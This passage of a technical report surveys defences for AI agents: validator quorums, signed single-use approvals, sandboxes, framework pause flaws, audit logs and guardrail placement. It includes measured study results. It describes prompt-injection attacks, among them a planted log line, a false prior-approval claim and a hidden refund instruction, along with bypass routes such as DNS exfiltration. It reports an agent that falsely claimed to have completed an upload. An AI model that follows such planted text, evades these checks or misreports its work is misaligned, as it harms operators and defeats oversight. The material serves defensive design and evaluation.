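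Requiring a majority of validators to approve an action reduces both wrong approvals and wrong rejections. Requiring unanimity nearly eliminates wrong approvals but rejects about one legitimate action in seven, so it suits only rare actions with severe consequences. Both rules would help less if the validators' errors were correlated.

The proposal's fallback rules can weaken its protection. If only one of the three validators responds to a critical action in time, its answer is enough, so an attacker who stops the other two from responding can leave the decision to a single validator. If no sufficiently different validator is available for a high-risk action, the system checks only numerical limits, and an action with no defined limit passes. Elsewhere, the paper requires the system to escalate high-risk and critical actions that lack validator consensus. An operator would have to decide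 which rule takes priority, and escalation is the safer choice. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the framework empirically.

### If the validator fails

A validator can fail despite these precautions, so the executor can check permission again before it acts. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*. Their pipeline has a supervisor that assigns tasks, a researcher that gathers information, a validator that reviews the action and an executor that changes a database of emails. The researcher and the validator use the same language model, gemma4:31b. They ran the full set of 36 safe and 24 unsafe tasks three times.

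In one attack, a compromised validator replaced the original and approved every task without consulting the model. With no further check, the executor carried out all the unsafe actions. When the executor had to verify a signed approval and separately look up whether the policy permitted the action, no unsafe action ran, even though the validator was still fully compromised.

In a further test, which they ran only once, the attacker held the signing key and could produce valid approvals. Checking the signature alone therefore stopped nothing, but looking up the policy alone stopped every unsafe action. A signature only shows who approved an action, so the executor needs another way to establish whether the action is allowed.

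Safin and colleagues caution that their main policy copied the benchmark's own labels, which mark each task as safe or unsafe, so the 0% rate shows only that the executor enforced the policy it was given. They repeated the attacks with a handwritten policy that lists the data each type of action may affect and does not use the labels. Again, no unsafe action ran. But the same group wrote the tasks and both policies, and the new policy agreed with the labels on all 60 tasks. A company's policy is unlikely to fit its real cases this closely.

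The policy lookup also receives only the action and the data involved, which protects it from hostile text but prevents it from judging whether the action suits the incident. If the policy lets the executor disable ordinary accounts, a compromised validator can still make the executor disable the wrong employee's account.

In the other attack, the validator worked normally but received a document, retrieved by the researcher, that falsely claimed someone had already approved the task. The validator rejected every unsafe task, but the false claim also led it to block 59.3% of the safe ones. With the executor's checks switched on, it blocked 49.1%. Safin and colleagues attribute the difference to variation in the validator's judgement, since the executor's checks can't make the validator approve more.

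They then added an "observer" between the researcher and the validator, which removed only claims of prior approval from the text. False denials fell from 49.1% to 7.4%. The validator also approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, up from none, but the executor's policy lookup stopped them all. However, the false claims were conspicuous and the observer used the same model as the validator, so subtler text might deceive both.

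## What ensures that only approved actions run?

A validator can reliably block actions only if the triage agent cannot act without its approval. Even without the firewall password, the agent might reach the firewall through a tool that isn't connected to the validator. Complete mediation therefore depends on which components hold the credentials, which connections the network permits, and whether the executor checks each approval before it acts.

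### Closing the other routes

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* shows one way to do this on Kubernetes. Like Jing, it assumes that an attacker already controls the agent. The components run in separate sections of the cluster, and each has its own account.

| Component | Role | Credentials | Outbound connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Propose actions | An account that can only call the language model | Name lookups, the gateway and the model |
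| Gateway | Validator | The means to exchange a user's token for a narrower one | The tool servers |
| Tool servers | Executors | Narrow rights to one system each | The system they serve |
| Sandboxes | Run code that an agent writes | None | None |

The agents have no network route to the Kubernetes API server, the interface that accepts changes to the cluster. Only the tool servers can use it, and they fetch any passwords they need from a separate store. They never include passwords in their results, so an attacker can't persuade an agent to reveal them.

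Separate accounts let each system give each component different rights and record which component made each request. They also let an operator cut off a hijacked agent's access by revoking its account, even if its process keeps running. The platform team must control what each account may do in the cloud, because an agent that could edit its own account settings could expand its rights.

The network blocks all outbound traffic except the connections in the table. These rules have to use host names because the addresses of outside services change, but the standard Kubernetes rules accept only addresses. On Amazon's managed service, an operator has to add other software to filter by host name. The agent can still send anything it reads to the model's provider, which it must be able to reach. It can also send data out through name lookups, because the example rules don't limit which names it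 may look up.

The agent must also be unable to write to the policy. In the Kubernetes design, agents have no rights to the objects that define access. *L3M* keeps each agent's permissions in a record that the agent never writes, and its file tools reject any path into the directory that holds a copy of it.

A second check inside the API server repeats some of the gateway's rules. For example, an attacker might write a log line telling agents to free capacity by shutting down the checkout service. If an agent proposes this, the gateway blocks it. If the gateway is misconfigured, the API server should still reject the change. But the published example of this check covers only accounts in the agents' section of the cluster, while the tool servers that make the changes run in another. An operator has to extend the check to the tool servers, as the architecture's list of components specifies.

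*Containing the Autonomous Operator* reports no measurements, so an operator needs to test the result. *ZeroGate* recommends calling the protected system directly with the agent's real credentials. It also recommends extending the test of switching off the validator to every other worker that might carry out the action. The test should include retries, background jobs and emergency procedures, since developers often add these later and may connect them directly to the protected system.

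### What can change after approval

Closing the other routes forces every action through the executor, but the executor must still check that the validator approved each one. In the Kubernetes design, the gateway suspends a proposal to restart a production service until an engineer approves it, which may take several minutes. Three things can go wrong during that wait or between the approval and the action.

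The request can change after it is approved, for example if a program replaces the address to be blocked. Someone can submit the same approval twice. The facts behind the approval can also change. Suppose a company has three administrators, and the validator approves disabling "m.silva" because the other two have working accounts. Before that action runs, the validator approves disabling each of the other two for the same reason. Each approval was correct when the validator issued it, but running all three actions locks out every administrator.

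An approval credential deals with the first two problems directly. It contains a digest of the exact action, an expiry time and a single-use identifier, which engineers call a nonce. The digest is the same kind of fingerprint that Fatmi's system attaches to its decisions:

h = H(S(a))

Here a is the canonical action, S writes its fields as text in a fixed order, and H is a standard hash function such as SHA-256. The order is fixed because the same fields in a different order would give a different digest.

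### Issuing and spending an approval

The following steps apply *ZeroGate*'s procedure to a block on 198.51.100.7 that lasts 24 hours:

1. The validator approves the canonical action and computes its digest, h.
2. It adds an expiry time, a new nonce and the version of the policy it used, then signs the whole credential with its private key.
3. The executor builds the request that it is about to send to the firewall and computes a new digest, h′, from that request.
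4. It locks its database of used nonces, so that no other process can spend the same credential at the same time.
5. It verifies the signature with the validator's public key and checks that h′ equals h, that the credential hasn't expired, that the nonce is unused and that the policy is still current.
6. It marks the nonce as used and writes a receipt in a single database transaction, so that either both changes take effect or neither does.
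7. Only after the database confirms the transaction does the executor send the request.

The third step fails if the executor copies the digest from the credential, because the comparison will then always succeed. The expiry check must also come after the wait for the lock. An earlier version of *ZeroGate* read the clock before waiting, so it could accept a credential that had expired during the wait. A test exposed the fault, and the developers fixed it and repeated their main experiments.

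The executor marks the nonce as used before it acts because this order makes a crash less dangerous. If the program stops between the two steps, the address remains unblocked and the credential can't be reused. In the opposite order, a crash could leave the address blocked and the credential still valid. The action could then run again, which would do little harm for a block but might for a restart or deletion.

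In a test of such a crash, *ZeroGate* refused to accept the pass again. The test software then recovered the saved request and completed it within the pass's original five minutes. In another test, eight processes presented the same pass at once and only one succeeded. Each test ran once, so the results show that the mechanism can work but not how often it fails.

A separate experiment removed individual checks and tested the gate on 1,360 simulated requests that it should refuse. With all checks in place, the gate allowed none of them and accepted all 100 legitimate requests.

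| Checks applied | Bad requests allowed (of 1,360) |
|---|---|
| All checks | 0 |
| All except the match with the exact action | 140 |
| All except whether the policy and other facts are current | 240 |
| Only the match with the exact action | 1,200 |
| Only the type of operation and its target | 1,300 |

The same researchers wrote the requests and the expected answers, so the numbers don't predict how often real attacks would succeed. They show that a digest is weak by itself, because a stale or already used approval can still match the action exactly.

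A credential also doesn't prove that the facts behind an approval are still true. *ZeroGate* compares the pass with a stored copy of the policy and state, but the two can match even when both are out of date. For the three administrators, the executor would have to count the working accounts in the staff directory right before each action, and process these actions one at a time.

The nonce stops a credential from being used twice only if both uses are checked against the same database. If a company runs two executors with separate databases for reliability, someone could use a copied credential once at each. The executors must either share a database or each accept credentials for different systems.

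Getting approval in advance shortens the final step. In cloud tests, 95% of requests that already had a pass got permission within 9.8 to 11.4 milliseconds, depending on the load. When a worker had to request the pass first, the range was 25 to 334 milliseconds. But preparing passes in batches made the whole process longer on average at every load. A triage agent would rarely benefit from advance approval, because it usually doesn't know which address to block until the alert arrives.

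### Exact actions, exact bytes and scoped tokens

*ZeroGate* approves one request at a time. *L3M* uses a similar rule for build files, which contain commands for assembling software. An agent may edit a build file, but only a person can approve it, and the approval is a digest of the bytes the person read. Any edit, even to a comment, invalidates the approval, so an agent cannot get a harmless file approved and then add a command under the same approval.

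An approval tied only to a file's bytes doesn't limit how often the file runs. It therefore suits a procedure that someone reviews once and uses many times, but approval for an irreversible action also needs a nonce and an expiry time. An approval tied to a file's bytes also doesn't cover other files that the approved file loads, unless the digest includes them.

Capability tokens are broader, because each one authorises a kind of operation within set limits, such as fetching pages from named hosts. When an agent starts, *L3M*'s runtime creates one token for each permission the agent has. Every operation that touches a file, the network or another program needs the matching token, which the runtime supplies. The model sees only the tools that its tokens cover, and the agent can't read the directory where the runtime stores them. Text that hijacks the model can change which operations the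 model requests but can't create a token.

In Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by Cloudflare, each task gets a credential that expires by the time the task ends. The software around the model holds the credential and a separate key that proves ownership, so a thief who copies only the credential can't use it. Under the standard Silverlock suggests, this proof covers a request's method and address but not its contents, so the software must freeze the complete request, authorise it and send that same copy.

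Silverlock also removes permissions during a task. If an agent asks for protected data, the system can first withdraw the agent's access to outside destinations. It releases the data only after every enforcement point confirms the change, and nothing can restore that access until someone authorises a new task.

| Mechanism | What it authorises | What limits its use | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
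| *ZeroGate*'s pass | One exact request | One use and a short life | The facts have changed since approval |
| *L3M*'s file approval | One file, byte for byte | Any edit withdraws it | Repeated runs, or changes in other files |
| *L3M*'s capability token | Operations within a fixed scope | The agent's permissions | A harmful action within the scope |
| Silverlock's task credential | Operations declared for one task | The task's life, and any permissions removed during it | A harmful action that the task permits |

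*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) measured the remaining risk of scoped tokens. An external monitor checked the signatures on stored instructions before a model could read them, and restricted file deletion to the area named in a token. The monitor rejected all 750 forged, altered, reused or unsigned records. No trial deleted a file outside a token's scope, although 83 attempts were made to do so. Checking only the text of the file path would have allowed 34 of those attempts.

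However, when the instruction came from a party with a valid token, files within the token's scope were deleted in 31 of 42 trials. The monitor could not judge whether those deletions were appropriate. Leong says the experiment tests whether fixed checks work as intended, not how well they resist an attacker who adapts. Leong released no code or data with the revised paper, which corrects the headline results of the first version.

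A triage agent can use both kinds of credential. A scoped token can let it read logs throughout an investigation, since approving every search would be slow. Blocking an address or disabling an account should require a credential for that exact action.

### Pauses that did not stop actions

Developers often build agents with a framework, which supplies ready-made functions to pause for approval, cancel a run or stop after a deadline. They might use the pause function as the approval step. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tests whether these functions prevent actions in six open-source frameworks.

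The test used four rules. No action that needs approval may take effect while a person is deciding, and a rejected action must never take effect. An action must not happen twice when a paused run resumes, and nothing may take effect after a cancellation or timeout. None of the six frameworks satisfied all four.

Five of the six frameworks can ask for approval before an action: LangGraph in its Python and JavaScript versions, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK. In all five, the pause stopped only the part of the work that had asked for approval. Another action in the same step could still take effect before a person clicked "reject", however quickly they responded. The sixth, CrewAI, asks for human feedback only after a tool has run.

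To find out when this happens, Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph. All 577 actions scheduled alongside the approval request took effect during the pause, while none of the 694 scheduled for later did. The cause is therefore the framework's scheduling, so a faster reviewer or a more careful model wouldn't fix it.

Khan then connected four language models to LangGraph and ran each one 300 times. An unapproved action took effect in 133 runs with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek. The counts differed because some models requested a consequential action together with harmless ones more often than others. Whenever a model did so, the action ran during the pause.

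These 215 failures in 1,200 runs don't show how common the problem is in practice, because Khan chose tasks that tend to produce it and put the approval request and the consequential action on parallel branches. On an independent benchmark, the models usually made changes one at a time, and none of the 71 sets of requests containing a change also contained a harmless lookup. An attacker can make that combination more likely. When a support ticket contained a hidden instruction to issue a refund, the four models produced the combination in 121 of 400 runs, and the refund took effect every time.

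The frameworks' documentation doesn't formally guarantee all four rules. Khan inferred them from the functions' names and descriptions, and calls the result a mismatch between what operators expect and what they get. This is still a serious problem for a security team, because a person who rejects an action will assume it didn't happen.

Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a separate program that each tool must consult immediately before it acts. It holds an action until someone approves or rejects it, records rejections, does not release the same action twice and blocks anything from a cancelled run. The frameworks schedule work as before, but a tool can't act until SoundGate releases the action. In the 1,200 live runs and the 400 with the hidden instruction, no unapproved action took effect. SoundGate added about one millisecond to each change.

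This protection applies only to tools connected to SoundGate. If a developer forgets to connect one, it acts without approval and without warning anyone. Khan therefore used operating-system controls to block each tool's network access to everything except the gate. An unconnected tool then produces an error the first time it tries to act, which developers are likely to notice. The Kubernetes design gets a similar benefit by blocking the agents' outbound traffic.

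The gate needs testing too. During development, a randomised test found a fault that could release one action twice, and a later mathematical check of the design found another that could record a released action as rejected. If a tool can't reach SoundGate, it must refuse to act. A held action that nobody reviews can wait indefinitely, so Khan suggests automatically rejecting it after a deadline. In a guardrail microservice, the executor should enforce the approval in the same way and not rely on the framework's pause, which is only a convenience for the agent.

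### Records the agent cannot edit

The log must let an investigator trace an action to its cause. Silverlock would record the task, the person who started it, the component that enforced the rule, the operation and its target, the policy decision and the outcome. The log should also distinguish reading data from changing it, because an agent that read 10,000 records poses a different problem from one that altered them. For a guardrail microservice, each entry also needs the action's digest and the credential's nonce, so the investigator can match the approval to the request.

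An approval and its effect need separate entries. *ZeroGate*'s receipt proves only that the gate permitted an action, and a crash can leave a receipt for an action that never ran. *ZeroGate* suggests showing operators four states: prepared, admitted, outcome pending and effect verified. To verify a firewall block, the system would have to read the rule back from the firewall. Otherwise, a security team might think it had contained an attack when the command never arrived.

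The proposing agent must not be able to edit these entries, because the text that hijacks an agent can also influence its account of what it did. Silverlock lets the model's reports supplement records from the enforcement points but not replace them. Write access could also let the agent weaken later decisions. If the validator counts earlier refusals or limits the number of blocks per hour, the agent could reset either count by deleting entries.

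In *L3M*, only the runtime writes to the agent's log, and it records each planned operation before starting it. If a crash leaves an operation without a recorded result, the log still shows that the operation was planned. SoundGate can save each decision to disk before it replies, and it won't start if it finds damage in the middle of its log. This prevents rejections from being lost, but when the log is damaged, all actions must wait until someone repairs the file.

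Logs also have gaps. Network logs may show that an agent contacted a server but not what it sent, and no component can record activity that bypasses it. Storing every prompt and reply would fill some of these gaps but would also put more passwords and personal data in the log. A better check is to compare the validator's records with those of the systems it protects. If the firewall contains a new rule with no matching approval, the change bypassed the validator.

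## How much harm does the split prevent, and how much legitimate work does it stop?

Jing tested a complete system with separate roles, which reduced the share of successful attacks from 98.3% to 7.7% but also refused 11.1% of harmless operations. These results come from one small benchmark. The operating system's sandbox, rather than the validator, caused the final drop in successful attacks and all of the mistaken refusals.

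### From direct execution to 7.7%

Jing's system divides the work among four roles on one Windows machine. The planner, a language model, proposes an action. The policy gate applies fixed rules to allow it, refuse it or ask a person, and treats silence as a refusal. The executor runs only actions with a valid approval credential. The auditor reviews the records but doesn't take part in the decision.

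The benchmark has 313 cases in five groups. They include 54 harmless operations, openly dangerous ones, dangerous commands disguised to get past a filter, and 31 attempts to change an action after its approval. Jing excludes five of the disguised commands from the main attack figures because the command interpreter would never run them, which leaves 117.

Jing ran the cases through eight variants of the system, with protections added step by step. The table shows the five that allow a direct comparison.

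| Variant | Disguised attacks permitted (of 117) | Harmless operations refused (of 54) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution, no gate | 115 (98.3%) | 0 |
| Gate that checks the command's text | 51 (43.6%) | 0 |
| Full division of roles | 36 (30.8%) | 0 |
| The same, with a check that files haven't changed since approval | 36 (30.8%) | 0 |
| The same, with the operating-system sandbox | 9 (7.7%) | 6 (11.1%) |

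The text rules alone stopped more than half of the attacks. The full division of roles stopped 15 more, but it added several protections at once, so the test can't show which helped. The file check made no difference against disguised commands because it is meant to catch changes to an approved action. It raised the number of those blocked from 19 to 28 out of 31.

Another variant accepted only typed requests, so it is the closest to a validator that works on canonical actions. It permitted 4 of 18 attacks, but the sample is small and the 95% confidence interval runs from 9% to 45%. The other 99 attacks were command lines, which this variant doesn't accept. Jing excludes them from the variant's score, although a validator that takes only typed actions would reject them too.

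The sandbox reduced the number of permitted attacks from 36 to 9. It limits which files a program can change, and blocked commands that targeted protected files in ways the gate's rules didn't detect. An executor therefore needs its own restrictions, in case the validator misclassifies an action.

All six false denials occurred because the gate allowed work in a temporary folder that the sandbox protected, so the executor could fail to carry out an approved action. Jing first counted 11 false denials, then found that five of those operations only read files, which the real sandbox permits.

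The gate itself refused no harmless operation, but this depends on how Jing counts requests for human approval. The main figures assume that the agent approves its own requests. This is cautious for attacks, but it also counts a harmless operation as completed when the gate would have paused it for human approval, so the 11.1% leaves out those interruptions.

### The same rule given as a prompt

Jing also tested whether a prompt could replace the gate. Jing instructed Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra to require explicit approval before any dangerous action. Each model then judged 150 of the cases five times, and Jing took the majority verdict.

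| Model | Disguised attacks permitted (of 59) | Harmless operations not carried out (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 53 (89.8%) | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 56 (94.9%) | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59 (100%) | 0 |

These figures make the models look less cautious than they were, because the scoring again counts a request for approval as permission. GPT-6 Astra never refused outright, but it asked for approval in 32.7% of its calls across all types of case. An attentive person reviewing those requests could have stopped some of the attacks. The table describes an agent that runs unattended and can approve its own requests.

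The models also often disagreed with themselves, even at the lowest temperature setting. All five verdicts matched in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model. The gate's fixed rules avoid this variation and need no model calls, while the models cost an average of $0.22 per attempted decision. The comparison with the full system is only approximate because the models judged a sample of the cases.

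### Four faults in the code

The four faults that Jing's tests exposed each affected a different part of the system.

| Fault | Effect | Why it was easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| An undefined variable in the code for two types of request | Every request of those types failed and became a refusal | The system appeared stricter |
| Several programs could write to the log at once | Records disappeared | The main test ran one case at a time, and its log was complete |
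| The executor missed some changes made after approval | Two of seven altered actions deleted a decoy file | Only a test that really ran the actions could show the damage |
| An approval remained valid after use | The same approval could authorise an action again | The first use looked normal |

The first fault shows why an attack rate means little without a false-denial rate. A gate that crashes on every request and fails closed would block every attack, along with all legitimate work. Jing fixed the lost records by locking the log during each write, which made writing about 4.5 times slower.

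### How far Jing's figures can be trusted

The study is a single-author preprint, and Jing built both the system and the benchmark. Jing also fixed faults that the benchmark exposed, so the final results partly reflect how well the system fits cases used to improve it.

The 7.7% depends on a model of how the sandbox should behave. To check it, Jing ran 94 of the attacks against a real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, five (7.6%) took effect. The close match is only limited support for the model, because the model had predicted that five of the 94 attacks would take effect, and none of them was among the five that did.

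A more direct test ran the same attacks with the sandbox on and off. In 88 valid pairs, the sandbox stopped 45 attacks that succeeded without it, and no attack succeeded only with the sandbox on. This is good evidence that the sandbox helps, but it doesn't confirm the exact rate.

Every case also begins with an action the agent has already proposed, so the 98.3% doesn't measure how often hostile text would take over an agent. In Shah's tests, that rate ranged from zero to 86.2% depending on the model. If an agent proposed the attacker's action in 20% of attempts, and the system permitted 7.7% of those proposals, about 1.5% of attempts would succeed. This estimate assumes that attacks that fool the agent are no more likely than others to pass the gate.

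### Combining a guard with a sandbox

Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, also tested the earlier step. Their agent read planted instructions during small programming tasks and decided for itself what to do. They counted an attack as harmful if a secret left the system, a protected file changed or the agent contacted a forbidden destination. They measured this from saved files and received messages rather than the defences' own logs.

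The study compared a guard, which checks proposed tool calls, with a sandbox that protects files and blocks the network. Some legitimate tasks required the agent to upload a report, which the sandbox prevented. In two further configurations, a program outside the sandbox therefore acted as an executor, sending the requests that the guard had approved.

| Configuration | Harmful attack runs, small set (of 14) | Harmful attack runs, larger set (of 36) | Harmless tasks completed, small set (of 8) | Harmless tasks completed, larger set (of 24) |
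|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 7 | 12 | 8 | 24 |
| Guard | 2 | 6 | 8 | 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Both, with approved requests sent from outside | 2 | 4 | 8 | 24 |
| The same, with a check of the message's content | 0 | 2 | 8 | 24 |

The sandbox alone prevented all observed harm but also stopped every harmless task that needed the network. Sending approved requests from outside the sandbox restored those tasks but let secrets out again, because the guard had checked that each message was going to a legitimate destination but hadn't checked what it contained. A validator would have the same weakness if its canonical action specified the recipient but left the message as free text.

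The content check stopped the leaks in the small set but missed them in both runs of one task in the larger set. In a follow-up, Singh and Srinivasa permitted only four exact messages. This blocked both attack runs, but it also blocked both harmless uploads because the agent had written a line break in a different form. When they kept the same four messages but normalised line breaks before the comparison, both harmless uploads succeeded and both attacks still failed.

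After each of the four refusals under the exact rule, the agent claimed to have published the report. Anyone relying on its account would have overestimated how much work it had completed.

These experiments are too small to establish how often attacks would succeed in practice. Even the zeros in the table leave considerable uncertainty. If n independent runs produce no harm, the highest harm rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is u, where:

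(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05

For 14 runs, u is about 19%, and for 36 runs it is about 8%. The real uncertainty is larger because the runs repeated the same tasks and so weren't fully independent. Some attacks also failed without any added defence, so their failure against a defended agent doesn't show that the defence worked.

The measurements can miss harm too. In a separate set of 72 runs, the automatic detector overlooked three leaks that a later search found. In another set of 80, the guard included an LLM judge, which reached its output limit in 12 of its 18 calls. The system failed closed and blocked those actions, but Singh and Srinivasa left the affected runs unscored because a block caused by an error doesn't show that the judge can recognise an attack. With the guard alone, 4 of the 8 scored attack runs caused harm. Another four attack runs were unscored, so the total for all 12 could be anywhere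 from 4 to 8.

All these tests used one locally run model and fixed attacks written by the researchers. They show that combining defences can reopen an attack route that one of them had closed, but they don't measure how often this happens in companies.

### Why most refusals would be mistakes

Even if a validator stops 92.3% of attacks, most of the proposals it refuses can still be harmless, because harmful proposals are usually rare.

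Suppose a triage agent makes 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are harmful. If Jing's rates applied, the system would refuse about 9 of the harmful proposals. It would also refuse 11.1% of the 990 legitimate ones, or about 110. Only 9 of the 119 refusals, or about one in 13, would be correct. In general:

P(harmful, given a refusal) = hd / (hd + (1 − h)f)

Here h is the share of proposals that are harmful, d is the share of harmful proposals that the system refuses, and f is the false-denial rate. In the example, h = 0.01, d = 0.923 and f = 0.111, which gives about 0.08. The next table uses different values of d and f but keeps h at 0.01, or 10 harmful proposals in 1,000.

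| Harmful proposals refused | Legitimate proposals refused | Total refusals | Share of refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92.3% | 11.1% | 119 | 8% |
| 100% | 11.1% | 120 | 8% |
| 92.3% | 1% | 19 | 48% |
| 92.3% | 0.1% | 10 | 90% |

Reducing false denials would raise the share of refusals that are correct much more than catching every harmful proposal, which would barely change it. Axelsson (1999) made the same argument about intrusion alarms in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. His example is a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected that operators would soon learn to ignore such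 a system.

The same calculation appears in *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting agents that exceed their instructions. An LLM judge caught 95.4% of rogue cases and wrongly flagged 5.6% of legitimate ones. Because 8.1% of the test cases were rogue, about 60% of its alerts were correct. With the same error rates, only about 15% would be correct if 1% of cases were rogue. A set of text patterns caught 86% of rogue cases but flagged 78% of legitimate ones, so 91% of its alerts on the test set were false.

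### Why the rates may differ in practice

A benchmark counts each case once, whereas real work repeats a few actions many times. If a security team's most common action needs the folder that Jing's sandbox protected, most of its work will fail, while a team that never uses that folder may see hardly any false denials. The 11.1% describes Jing's mix of 54 operations, and even for that mix the confidence interval runs from 5.2% to 22.2%.

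People also disagree about which actions are legitimate. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, asked a language model to label 125 difficult actions while playing three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The "pragmatic" reviewer labelled 87 actions safe, and the "cautious" one 45. The reviewers were simulated, but the result shows how a false-denial rate can depend on who writes the labels.

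Error rates can also differ between prepared attacks and the mistakes agents make in real work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks the actions of Claude Code, a programming agent. The classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send out data and 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to.

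The classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls that Anthropic treats as harmless, far below Jing's 11.1%. Its fast first stage blocked 8.5% of the harmless calls and missed 6.6% of the real overreaching actions. A second stage reviewed what the first had flagged, which removed most of the false denials but raised the miss rate to 17%. At the final rates, the example of 1,000 proposals would produce about 12 refusals, of which about 8 would be correct.

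This calculation is only an illustration, because it combines rates from two different sets of actions and programming differs from security operations. A security team can get a better estimate by running the validator on its own past proposals without enforcing the result. By the formula for u, about 300 independent legitimate proposals with no refusals would support the claim that the false-denial rate is below 1%.

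### What this means for reviewers

If a person spent three minutes reviewing each of the 119 refusals, the work would take about six hours. Nearly all of that time would go to restoring the 110 legitimate actions, which look much the same as the nine harmful ones scattered among them.

People are bad at reviewing the actions an agent proposes. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each used a programming agent that, partway through, asked them to approve one clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them rejected it, whereas the automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests.

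Anthropic was arguing for its own classifier. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and security analysts protecting their own network may be more careful. But if the analysts performed like the testers, they would release about eight of the nine harmful actions that the validator had refused, undoing nearly all of the validator's protection.

Sending more decisions to people can therefore make a system less safe. Turan simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first 25 actions, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further action, down to a minimum of 20%. When the system escalated all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones went ahead. When it escalated 64% of the actions, 42% of the dangerous ones went ahead. The exact numbers mean little because Turan chose difficult cases and assumed the rate of fatigue, but the simulation shows how unnecessary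 requests can tire a reviewer and make them more likely to approve a dangerous action.

Reviewers also need to see what an action would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command without explaining its effect on the files. A canonical action can help, since a reviewer can understand "disable the account of m.silva and end her open sessions" without interpreting a command.

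A team can measure its reviewers by adding known harmful proposals to the queue, with the executor disconnected for those cases. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) recommends a similar test for companies that develop advanced AI, where less than 0.01% of agents' activity reaches dedicated human safety review. The test would measure how many planted flaws get past both the automatic monitors and the human reviewers, and how much time passes between an agent's action and a repair.

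Grouping refusals by cause can save reviewers much of their time. Jing's six false denials all arose because the gate and the sandbox had different lists of writable folders. An engineer could fix this by giving both the same list, so reviewers wouldn't have to handle each denial separately.

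## Is a separate service better than guardrails inside the agent's process?

A separate service still works if an attacker takes over the agent's process, and it lets one team manage the policy for many agents. A guardrail inside the process is simpler to run, can read the agent's context directly and doesn't depend on the network. Neither covers everything an agent can do. For example, a service that checks only tool calls won't detect a script that changes a file or contacts another machine by itself.

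Developers can put a check in four places:

- A library or hook is code inside the agent's own process that runs before each tool call.
- A sidecar is a separate program that serves one agent, usually on the same machine.
- A shared service, often called a gateway, handles requests from many agents and usually runs on other machines.
- The kernel is the core of the operating system. Programs go through it to open files, start other programs or use the network, so a check there can cover all of these operations.

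A guardrail microservice can be a sidecar or a shared service.

| | Library or hook | Sidecar | Shared service | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If an attacker controls the agent's process | The attacker can disable the check | The check survives if it has its own account | The check survives | The check survives unless the attacker breaks the kernel |
| Coverage | Tool calls that pass through the agent's software | Requests that pass through the sidecar | Requests that pass through the service, from all its agents | File, program and network operations on one machine |
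| Context | The agent's session and the full tool call | Whatever the agent sends, plus the sidecar's own lookups | The same, plus activity across agents | File paths, addresses and related programs |
| Extra time for fixed rules | Very little | A local message | A network trip | Very little |
| If the check fails | One agent stops | One agent stops | All connected agents stop | A serious fault can stop the machine |
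| Policy updates | Must reach every agent | Must reach every sidecar | One change covers all agents | Must reach every machine |
| Operating effort | Lowest | One more program per agent | One critical service to secure and scale | Specialist work that can depend on the kernel version |

### What an attacker can do to the check

Taking over the agent's process is more serious than prompt injection, because the attacker can run code with the process's access to memory, files and credentials. Son argues in *Governed MCP* (2026) that code inside the agent's process has the same privileges as the agent, so an attacker who controls the process can also control a guardrail inside it.

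This matters less if the agent can't run code. The triage agent built by Koutidis and colleagues can only return an assessment and one of six intents. Ordinary software reads that output and calls the check every time, whatever the model writes. An in-process check can therefore be as hard for a hijacked model to bypass as a remote one.

But this protection lasts only while the agent stays that limited. If a developer later adds a tool that runs scripts or edits the agent's files, the model may gain a way to change the check. An attacker may also get control through a flaw in the software that reads the logs, or through a malicious library that the agent loads. A separate service protects the check in all these cases, even if the developers didn't expect them.

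A sidecar gives this protection only if the operator separates it properly from the agent. If it runs under the agent's account, an attacker who controls the agent may be able to stop it or rewrite its policy. Even if the sidecar has its own account, an attacker who gains administrator rights on the shared machine controls both the sidecar and the agent.

Son moves the check into the kernel of an experimental operating system called Anima OS, where agents run in a restricted environment and reach their tools through functions the kernel provides. Son traced 59 routes from programs to the system and found that six reached protected resources without passing the check. The first version of the paper had claimed complete coverage of 123 routes. So a check in the kernel doesn't guarantee complete mediation either, and an operator still has to test each route.

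The kernel also adds a lot of code that people must trust. Anima OS has about 286,000 lines, about 194,000 of them in the kernel, whereas Jing's governance layer has 1,635. The comparison is a little unfair because Jing's layer also relies on Windows, but an organisation can review a small validator much more easily than a new operating system.

### Which actions each placement covers

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) compares guardrail placements by listing 15 "action paths", or routes by which an agent's decision can take effect, and working out which ones each of eight designs covers. The first design has no control and covers none of the paths.

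Three designs use a gateway. The simplest checks tool calls sent over HTTP. The second also blocks direct connections from the agent to the network, and the third routes calls to local tools through the gateway as well.

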